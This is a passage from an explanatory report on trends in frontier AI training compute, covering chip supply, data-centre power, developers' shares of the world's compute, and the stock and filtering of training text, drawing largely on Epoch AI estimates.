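We can roughly divide the 5× yearly growth among the four factors. Runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year and utilisation has risen by about 1.1×. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has grown by about 1.62× a year. The rest, about 2× a year, must come from using more chips.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
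|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.0× | 43% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.62× | 30% |
| Length of run | 1.4× | 21% |
| Utilisation | 1.1× | 6% |

The shares are approximate because the growth rates come from different periods and sets of models. But Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also finds that using more chips has probably been the main driver of growth since 2018.

### What a run costs

Renting 100,000 H100s for 100 days, or 240 million chip-hours, would cost $480 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training Grok 4 cost a similar amount, around $500 million. Buying the chips would cost about $2.8 billion at $28,000 each, excluding servers, networks and buildings, but the buyer could use the chips for other work after the run.

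In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues charged each run only for the part of the hardware's useful life it used. They found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. They also added up the full cost of developing several models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47–67% of this cost, research staff (including their company shares) 29–49%, and electricity only 2–6%.

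Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. Multiplied by the 1.49× yearly gain in computing speed per dollar, this gives the 5.2× growth in compute calculated earlier. But the two figures cover different periods, since the 1.49× starts only in 2023. An older estimate of 1.35× gives 4.7×, which is also within Epoch AI's range. Spending is the main driver under both estimates, accounting for 76% of the growth with the newer one and 81% with the older.

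The factors in the table imply a similar rate of cost growth. Developers pay for more chips and longer runs, and the launch price of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has risen about 15% a year. Together these would multiply costs by 2.0 × 1.4 × 1.15 = 3.2 a year.

It is uncertain how long spending can grow like this. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the hardware for the largest training run in 2030 will cost about $200 billion if training compute keeps growing 4.6× a year. That spending might level off at $30 billion if AI disappoints investors, or reach $1 trillion if they expect AI to automate much of the economy. The researchers had lowered their two higher scenarios because the first versions would have required an unreasonable amount of power.

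### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Lengthening a run is an easy way to get more compute from the same chips, but the gain eventually disappears. A developer who starts a long run commits to the methods, and mostly to the chips, available at the start. A rival who starts later can use better methods and chips and still finish at the same time.

Suppose a developer wants to finish a model on a fixed date. A run of L years has to start L years earlier. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, the effective compute of the run is proportional to:

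L × g^(−L)

This is greatest when L = 1/ln(g). Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Its 90% interval is wide, at six to 14 months, mainly because the pace of improvement in methods is uncertain.

A developer loses little by stopping well before this limit. By the same formula, a six-month run and a one-year run each get about 94% of the greatest possible effective compute, but the one-year run uses the chips for twice as long. The limit is also not strict, because engineers can add new chips in the middle of a run.

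At the current growth rate, leading runs will reach the limit in about May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the limit at a year and the date at March 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer while the other factors kept growing, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. It could fall further, because Epoch AI's estimates of past growth in the combined speed of the chips in a leading run range from 2.4× to 3.2× a year.

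Developers could compensate by building large data centres faster or by splitting a run between several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia computing power grows only about 2.3× a year. Individual runs can grow faster than that only by taking a rising share of all chips, which cannot continue indefinitely.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments

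Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, which is everything done to the model afterwards, including reinforcement learning. The reasoning models released from September 2024 changed this. Epoch AI estimates that the new reinforcement-learning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that once needed $200 million and $2 million. The saving is a rough average and varies from test to test.

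This is probably why OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and training tasks than OpenAI had time to prepare, and competitors were already ahead in programming. Other companies also limited their training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, so the 5× trend describes the largest models and not necessarily the best ones.

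By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match it in eight months, and further increases would then be as expensive as enlarging pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected this pace to last little more than a year and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the second prediction. Developers do not publish how they now divide a run's compute between the two stages.

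The final training run uses only a small part of the compute that goes into developing a model. Researchers first test ideas on smaller models, and many of those tests fail. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so even a run as expensive as Grok 4's would have taken only about 6% of the 2025 budget. GPT-5 therefore probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

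Developers could also do much larger runs if they gave up other work. OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At 40% utilisation, those chips could have done 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 12 times the compute used to train Grok 4, but OpenAI would have had to stop its experiments and ChatGPT. Compute budgets have kept growing since. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, about 20 times the cost of training Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

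A model's total training compute is not always clearly defined. If developers use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, for example, an analyst has to decide whether to count the large model's own training towards the smaller model's total.

### What became of the 2018 trend

If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlexNet, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 1.8 × 10³¹ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 1/35,000 of that. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, the larger run would have cost about $18 trillion, more than half of the yearly output of the United States.

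Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to end the trend eventually. In 2012 a record run needed only two graphics cards, so researchers at large companies could increase their compute a thousandfold with machines their employers already owned. After that they needed new chips, and compute could grow only as fast as budgets and chips allowed. Growth of 5× a year from AlexNet would have reached 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, close to the estimate for Grok 4.

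## The supply of chips, memory, power and buildings

An AI developer with a large budget still has to wait for factories to make chips and for builders to finish a data centre with enough power to run them. Which of these steps is slowest has changed several times since 2023.

### From silicon to a finished chip

The arithmetic circuits of an AI chip are on a logic die, a piece cut from a disc of silicon called a wafer. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the die and the stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC makes the die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before.

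Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design most of these chips. In 2025 they used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of the advanced wafers. Most of the other wafers went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so AI chip designers who needed more wafers could outbid the makers of those products. They had almost nobody left to outbid for packaging and HBM, so their supply of both could grow only as fast as manufacturers added equipment.

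Packaging was the step that most limited chip supply in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but industry analysts think it grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, more than doubling each year on average. By then, the four designers left 15–20% of that capacity for other companies.

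Memory then became the bottleneck, because newer chips need much more of it and the designers were also making more chips. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. In the second half of 2025 the designers used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), even though American export controls had just removed Chinese customers from the market. The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

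Memory makers have struggled to catch up. In May 2026 all three had effectively sold out, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the machines in them. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. If so, the industry will have taken almost three years to meet the jump in demand of early 2025.

The supply of wafers may be the next constraint. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which began shipping in 2026, use TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, and AI will take a larger share of that process's output. Once AI companies are among the main customers, they can gain less capacity by outbidding phone makers, and a new chip factory takes several years to build and equip.

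Even with these shortages, a single supplier can still grow quickly. Broadcom, which develops custom AI chips with Google and OpenAI, shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That was 65% more than in the previous quarter, and because the chips were also more powerful, their total computing power doubled to two million H100-equivalents. Some of this growth may have reduced the number of chips other designers could supply, since they all buy memory from the same three makers.

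### Servers, buildings and electricity

Server makers put the finished chips into machines with ordinary processors, network equipment and more memory, and a data-centre operator installs them. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, needed about three months to get from delivery to first income, and by the end of that year it needed only weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A chip can be running about half a year after TSMC makes its die.

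Buildings take much longer than chips. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in a little under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A company therefore has to start building more than a year before TSMC starts making the chips that will go inside, and if construction is late, the chips will arrive before the building is ready.

By September 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, doubted whether customers would be able to put its AI chips to use on time, because of delays in finishing building shells and in getting memory, which Broadcom does not supply. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) quotes him telling analysts, "We can ship significantly more." The company expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips and related parts over two years, but Tan warned that not all of the 30 gigawatts of data centres they are meant for would necessarily be running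 by then.

A chip seller has an interest in blaming delays on others, but Tan was defending a sales forecast that some analysts thought too low, which makes the explanation more believable. Tan also said Broadcom would raise the forecast if it could secure more supplies, so buildings were not the only limit.

Electricity supply affects where companies build data centres and how long they wait, but up to late 2026 it had not stopped them from building larger ones. A one-gigawatt site draws about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, and it usually needs new transmission lines and substations. Utilities can take years to provide these, so some developers generate their own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. Such workarounds have kept the largest sites growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

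### How much computing power the world adds

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about sixfold growth in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed a little further since, but the evidence is too weak to be sure. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin chips by July 2026, so a slowdown could also be a lull between two generations of chips.

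Epoch AI's earlier estimate was 3.3× a year, or a doubling every seven months. The two figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. The older one comes from a single line fitted to the logarithm of quarterly sales from 2022 to the end of 2025, and the surge of 2023 makes that line steeper. Sales rose from roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 530,000 in the last quarter of 2023. One year of 6× growth and two years of 2.5× growth multiply to 37.5×, an average of 3.3× a year. The lower figure is the better guide to current growth.

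These figures are estimates based on company accounts. Epoch AI divides a chip designer's revenue by the likely average price of its chips, and has to guess how many of each model the designer sold. The figures for Amazon and Huawei are the least certain.

By the end of 2025, the industry had sold AI chips with a total capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million were running if chips go into use a quarter after their sale, or 12 million if the delay is two quarters. The total sold had tripled during 2025, so about 13 million were sold that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, the total will pass 50 million by the end of that year.

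The first 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over ten gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. This figure excludes the rest of the server and the cooling. By July 2026, AI's total power draw had reached tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York State.

### Why capacity for running agents grew faster

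H100-equivalents measure how fast chips do arithmetic, but a model in use is often limited by how fast the chip can read from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as one byte each, needs about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion, to produce a token. A single H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, enough for about 14,000 tokens. But for each token it generates for a single user, the chip also has to read all 70 gigabytes of parameters from memory. It can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so that user would get at most 48 tokens a second.

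Operators get around this by serving many users at once, since one reading of the parameters can produce a token for each of them. But the model must also keep a record of each user's text so far in memory. Agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, build up very long records, so each chip can hold fewer records. Large models are also spread over many chips, which must exchange results for every token.

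Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used the index to compare that growth with the 2.6× growth in 8-bit computing power. The average unit of rated computing power thus became about 1.8 times as useful for inference. This gain probably depends on the type of work, and could well be different for short conversations, which need less memory than long agent tasks.

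Demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). The rise in H100 rental prices in early 2026 is consistent with this.

### The largest sites and the projection to 2030

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) built the first large public dataset of the machines that developers train on. They ran automated Google searches for every 12-day period between 2019 and early 2025, used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and then checked each machine by hand. The dataset includes about 500 machines that each stood on one campus, used AI chips and were at least 1% as fast as the fastest such machine at the time. To estimate growth rates, they fitted trends to the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they started running.

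The speed of these leading machines grew 2.5× a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6×. Their hardware cost grew 1.9× a year and their power needs 2.0×. Companies owned about 40% of the total computing power in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, with about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, so a few secret machines could change the results.

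If the trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power. It would be as fast as 20 million H100s, which equals the combined speed of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but that it would be very hard to get so much power in one place.

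Epoch AI now uses satellite images and building permits to track the largest data centres, which makes it possible to check the projection's accuracy so far. The table gives capacity in H100-equivalents.

| Date | Projection from 2025 | Largest sites |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 760,000 (Meta's Prometheus, May 2026) |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 1.1 million (Colossus 2, planned for July 2026) |
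| June 2028 | 3 million | 3.7 million (Meta's Hyperion, planned for January 2028) |
| June 2030 | 20 million | – |

The industry is ahead of the projection. The 2.5× average combines slow growth at the start with very fast growth at the end. The speed of the leading machine rose only sevenfold between June 2019 and June 2024, and then xAI's first Colossus raised it another eightfold in nine months. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3× a year.

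Costs are also ahead of projections. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. The projection for mid-2026 was 0.6 gigawatts and $14 billion, although the $14 billion excludes the building.

Plans for later sites may slip. If Hyperion used only B300 chips, which draw 1,400 watts each and equal about 2.5 H100s, its chips would need about two gigawatts, the same as the projection for mid-2028. Capacity would then have to grow only about 2× a year to reach 20 million H100-equivalents by June 2030. The largest sites are now growing faster than that, but no known plan comes close to nine gigawatts of chips on one campus. Developers may not need a campus that large, because they can split a training run between sites. Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company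 machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required.

A 2024 forecast by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI has also held up fairly well. They examined four possible limits on training runs up to 2030: power, chip production, data, and the time it takes to move data through a very large system. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would probably be feasible, and that power and chips were the tightest limits.

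They expected packaging and HBM to restrict chip production, and both later did. According to Pilz and colleagues, they thought the number of chips made could grow between 1.3× and 2× a year. Computing power sold has grown 2.5× a year, so if the average chip gets about 1.6× faster each year, the number of chips has grown about 1.6× a year, near the middle of that range. They also extrapolated that the largest run in 2030 would use six gigawatts of power. That is over five times the capacity of New Carlisle, but four years of annual doubling would exceed it.

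China has had much less access to this supply. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits on wafers. Chinese chipmakers have also lost their main source of HBM. Samsung alone shipped about seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new controls cut off the trade. Huawei's two main AI chips added only about 130,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 3% of world sales. Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Smuggling fills some of the gap. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that about $3 billion of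 chips reached China through Malaysia, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their 2023 price.

### Growing by taking a larger share

OpenAI's computing capacity has grown faster than the world's. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because chips also improved, its computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The world's capacity tripled in 2025.

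According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A developer can therefore expand by outbidding another user for existing chips, even if no new ones are made. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

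The table shows how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The shares are based on an assumed total of 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
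| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | – | 38% |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because Google and Meta also use chips to choose which adverts and posts to show, and Google rents many to other firms.

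A rising share can make up for slow growth in world supply, but not for long. Suppose a developer has 10% of the world's computing power and grows 4× a year while the world grows 2.5×. Its share is multiplied by 4/2.5 = 1.6 each year, so it has 16% after one year, 26% after two, 41% after three and 66% after four. Just before the end of the fifth year, it would need every AI chip in the world. In general, a developer with share s reaches this point after

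t = ln(1/s) / ln(g/w)

years, where g is its own yearly growth factor and w is the world's.

Several developers growing together reach the limit sooner. If all five in the table grew 4× a year from their combined 38%, they would need 98% of the world's computing power after two years, at the end of 2027. They would have longer if the world's computing power grew faster. If it grew 3× a year, as it did in 2025, the developer with 10% would have eight years and the group of five a little over three. But the practical ceiling is well below 100%, because Google and Meta will not give up the chips that run their advertising, and many other companies and governments want chips too. With a ceiling of 50% and the growth rates in the first example, the developer with 10% would have less than three and a half years.

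The leading developers may not keep growing this fast. Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Both rates are faster than the growth in the industry's total spending, so the two companies' shares of that total have probably risen again this year.

Once they can take no more computing power from others, theirs can grow only as fast as the world's. Keeping up 4× annual growth would then require a much faster build-out, with spending on chips and data centres growing 2.7× a year if a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing speed each year. Epoch AI suggests that this spending might be about $1 trillion in 2027, so it would have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of the yearly output of the United States. Epoch AI argues that this could happen only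 if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Otherwise, growth in computing power would slow but not stop. Even if spending stayed flat, the world's stock would keep growing for several years, because each year's new chips would add to those already running.

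## Training data, its quantity and its quality

Larger training runs need more text as well as more chips. If a developer follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute, so 5× yearly growth in compute calls for about 2.2× as many tokens each year. Chip production can expand, but the amount of text people write does not double every year.

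### How much text there is

Most of the world's data is little use for training a language model. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026) estimates that the world produced 6.9 petabytes (6.9 million gigabytes) of data a second in 2025, only a tenth of it original. Video makes up about 75% of mobile traffic, according to Exploding Topics. FutureCIO's *IDC calls for more storage to store data* reports that less than 2% of the data created or copied in 2020 survived into 2021.

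By comparison, the text on all the web pages that search engines index would fill about 1.75 petabytes, which is a quarter of a second of that output. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much of this text developers could use. They started from a simple product:

tokens = number of pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Google's index has roughly 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. By these figures, the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion.

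| Stock | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | – |
| Video | 1,350 | – |

The last two rows count an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted for quality and repetition. They judged that developers could use 10–40% of web text without making their models much worse, and that training on the same text several times could be worth three to five times as much as training on it once. Taking 20% and a factor of four as middle values gives about 400 trillion tokens. Their main estimate is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The stock of distinct, good text is therefore about 100 trillion tokens, and the rest of the estimate comes from repetition.

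The forecast of when a single training run would use this entire stock averages two projections. One extends the past growth of training sets, 2.4× a year. The other takes a forecast of compute and applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which turns C = 6ND into D = √(20C/6). The projected training set equals the stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A leading run would then use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, they would reach the limit in 2027, and with 100 times as many, in 2025.

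The same group had forecast in 2022 that good text would run out by 2024. It revised the forecast because of two findings by other researchers. Carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and scientific papers do, which made the estimated stock of good text about five times larger. Models can also be trained on the same text more than once without much loss. Both findings came within two years, so the current estimate could also change a lot.

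### Has the limit arrived?

Epoch AI finds that the training sets of language models have grown 3.7× a year since 2010. The table shows some of the largest sets. Its last figure comes from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

| Model | Date | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | March 2023 | 4.9 |
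| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | more than 32 |

Growth in the published figures seems to have stopped after April 2025. Had it continued at 2.4× a year, the largest training set would have reached about 100 trillion tokens by June 2026. Other developers that published figures in 2026 trained on even fewer tokens than DeepSeek. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model released on the same day, so the larger figure is doubtful.

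This could mean that good text is running out. But the developers who publish their token counts mostly have less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, and they may prefer better text to more of it. Token counts also depend on how a developer splits text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under other common methods.

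For the largest runs, we have to estimate the amount of training data from compute. Parekh (2026) quotes a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs √(20 × 10²⁷/6), or about 58 trillion tokens. At 100 tokens per parameter, it needs about 130 trillion. The stock of distinct, good text is well above the first figure, but reaching the second would require repeating some text. Reinforcement learning probably took part of the compute, which would lower both estimates.

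The largest developers are therefore close to having to train on good text more than once, but a run using the whole effective stock would need about 50 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. If compute grows 5× a year, that run would come in early 2029. Even then, a developer could add parameters while keeping the text fixed. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would give gains equivalent to at most another hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off.

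Training text runs out much sooner in languages other than English. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If the 1.3% share also held for text, the indexed web would have about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, and perhaps 1.3 trillion after filtering. Chinese models can learn most general skills from English text, but not everything about Chinese law, history or slang.

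### From web page to training set

Developers usually start with Common Crawl's archive instead of crawling the web themselves. A program then extracts the plain text, which makes up 5–10% of a typical page, and discards the code, menus and layout. DCLM-Pool, an open collection made this way from all of Common Crawl before 2023, has 240 trillion tokens.

Simple filters then remove the most obvious rubbish. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a sample of DCLM-Pool survived each filter:

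| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Keep pages in English | 28.2% |
| Drop pages that repeat themselves | 45.3% |
| Keep pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| All of these and several similar filters | 13% |
| The same, plus deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Deduplication removes copies of the same text, which waste computation and encourage the model to memorise. Developers deduplicate at several levels, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deduplicating computer code at the file level.

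A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page. For FineWeb-Edu, a popular open collection, researchers had a large model, Llama 3 70B, rate 450,000 pages for educational value. They trained a small model to predict those ratings, ran it over 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages with high scores. The small model matters because running a 70-billion-parameter model over the whole web would take about as much compute as a large training run. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a model trained on the filtered pages needs about an eighth as many tokens to do equally well. Developers have copied the method for other languages. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that trained its classifier on ratings from a 32-billion-parameter Chinese model.

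Finally, the developer decides how much of each kind of text to use. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science, and a later stage with about 20 billion tokens of long documents chosen mainly for science and engineering. The developers of Motif 3 changed the mixture continuously during training. About 70% of their text came from collections published by Nvidia, so even this step has become partly standardised, with one company preparing data that others use.

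### When filtering stops helping

Filtering makes each token more useful but leaves fewer of them. To weigh these effects, Mohri and colleagues took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models on the original and each version for many passes. The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, always did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, provided they trained for long enough. A large model eventually learns all it can from a small filtered set, but it can keep learning from the larger unfiltered one.

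Researchers even added pages with their words in random order to the training data. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these mixtures than without the extra pages. A shuffled page about France still shows that "Paris" and "France" tend to occur together.

Extrapolation suggests that training on all of DCLM-Pool could give better results than training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 1,000 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, so filtering should remain worthwhile for some years. The extrapolation is long, however, because the largest sample tested was only 1/24,000 of the pool.

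A German experiment seems to contradict this. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, high-quality set beat one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one, with no sign of a limit after seven passes. But those models were trained on the larger set only once, whereas Mohri's large models were trained repeatedly on both kinds of data until they stopped improving. There may also be no need to choose between quality and quantity. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes labelling each text with its quality and keeping all of the texts, which worked better than discarding the worst, and the advantage grew with compute.

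### How many times a model can reread

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, and that further passes help less and less until about the fortieth. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, use the same kind of formula for the value of U distinct tokens that a model reads r times:

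effective tokens = U × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

The constant r₁ sets how fast the benefit fades. If it is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes 10.5 times, and 40 passes 14.9 times. At that value of r₁, the total can never exceed 16 times the original text, however many passes are made.

Developers can repeat a scarce text more often if they mix it with plenty of other material. In over 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues combined small amounts of scarce text, such as German or mathematics, with abundant English web pages. The best number of repetitions for the scarce text rose to 15–20, because the new material in the English pages slowed memorisation. This figure may be too high for the largest models, since the study tested models of up to only 805 million parameters and the larger ones memorised faster. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) also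 found that larger models should make fewer passes over a fixed amount of distinct text.

### Why developers exceed 20 tokens per parameter

A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens and then processes T tokens for users needs about

6ND + 2NT

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter counts only the FLOP used to train a model, not the FLOP used to run it over its lifetime. Developers who expect heavy use therefore train smaller models on more text, which is called overtraining.

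By the corrected scaling law, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, to reach the same loss. Training it would take 30% more compute, an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. But once trained, it would use 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP for every token it processed, which would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024. At that rate, generating 2.5 trillion tokens would take about 20 days.

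Small models are trained on far more data per parameter than this. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, about 95 times the rule's ratio. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained at about 10 times the rule's ratio, because overtraining a large model costs more.

Reasoning models strengthen the case for smaller models, because they generate long answers and developers often let them try a problem several times. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, it solves it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. Suppose a large model solves a given problem 30% of the time and a model half its size solves it 20% of the time. Two attempts by the smaller model succeed 36% of the time, provided there is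 a way to identify the correct answer.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the scaling law to include repeated attempts at inference and fitted it to 106 small models. On all eight tasks, the best model was much smaller, and trained on many more tokens per parameter, than the 20-token rule suggests. They then trained such models and confirmed that these did better for the same inference budget. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were easy, so the exact ratios may not carry over to large models.

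Overtraining makes text scarcer, but the pressure is weakest on the largest models, which would otherwise run out first.

### Better data or better models?

Developers have improved both their data and their model designs, and it is hard to tell from a finished model which helped more. In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that separated their effects. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a publicly documented recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from 2025. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens of pages that Reddit users recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger set that a classifier selected from the whole web.

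They trained every recipe on every collection, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for the comparisons over time. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss is not comparable between collections when some are easier to predict than others. They measured each improvement as a compute-efficiency gain, which is the compute the 2019 version needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the newer version needs.

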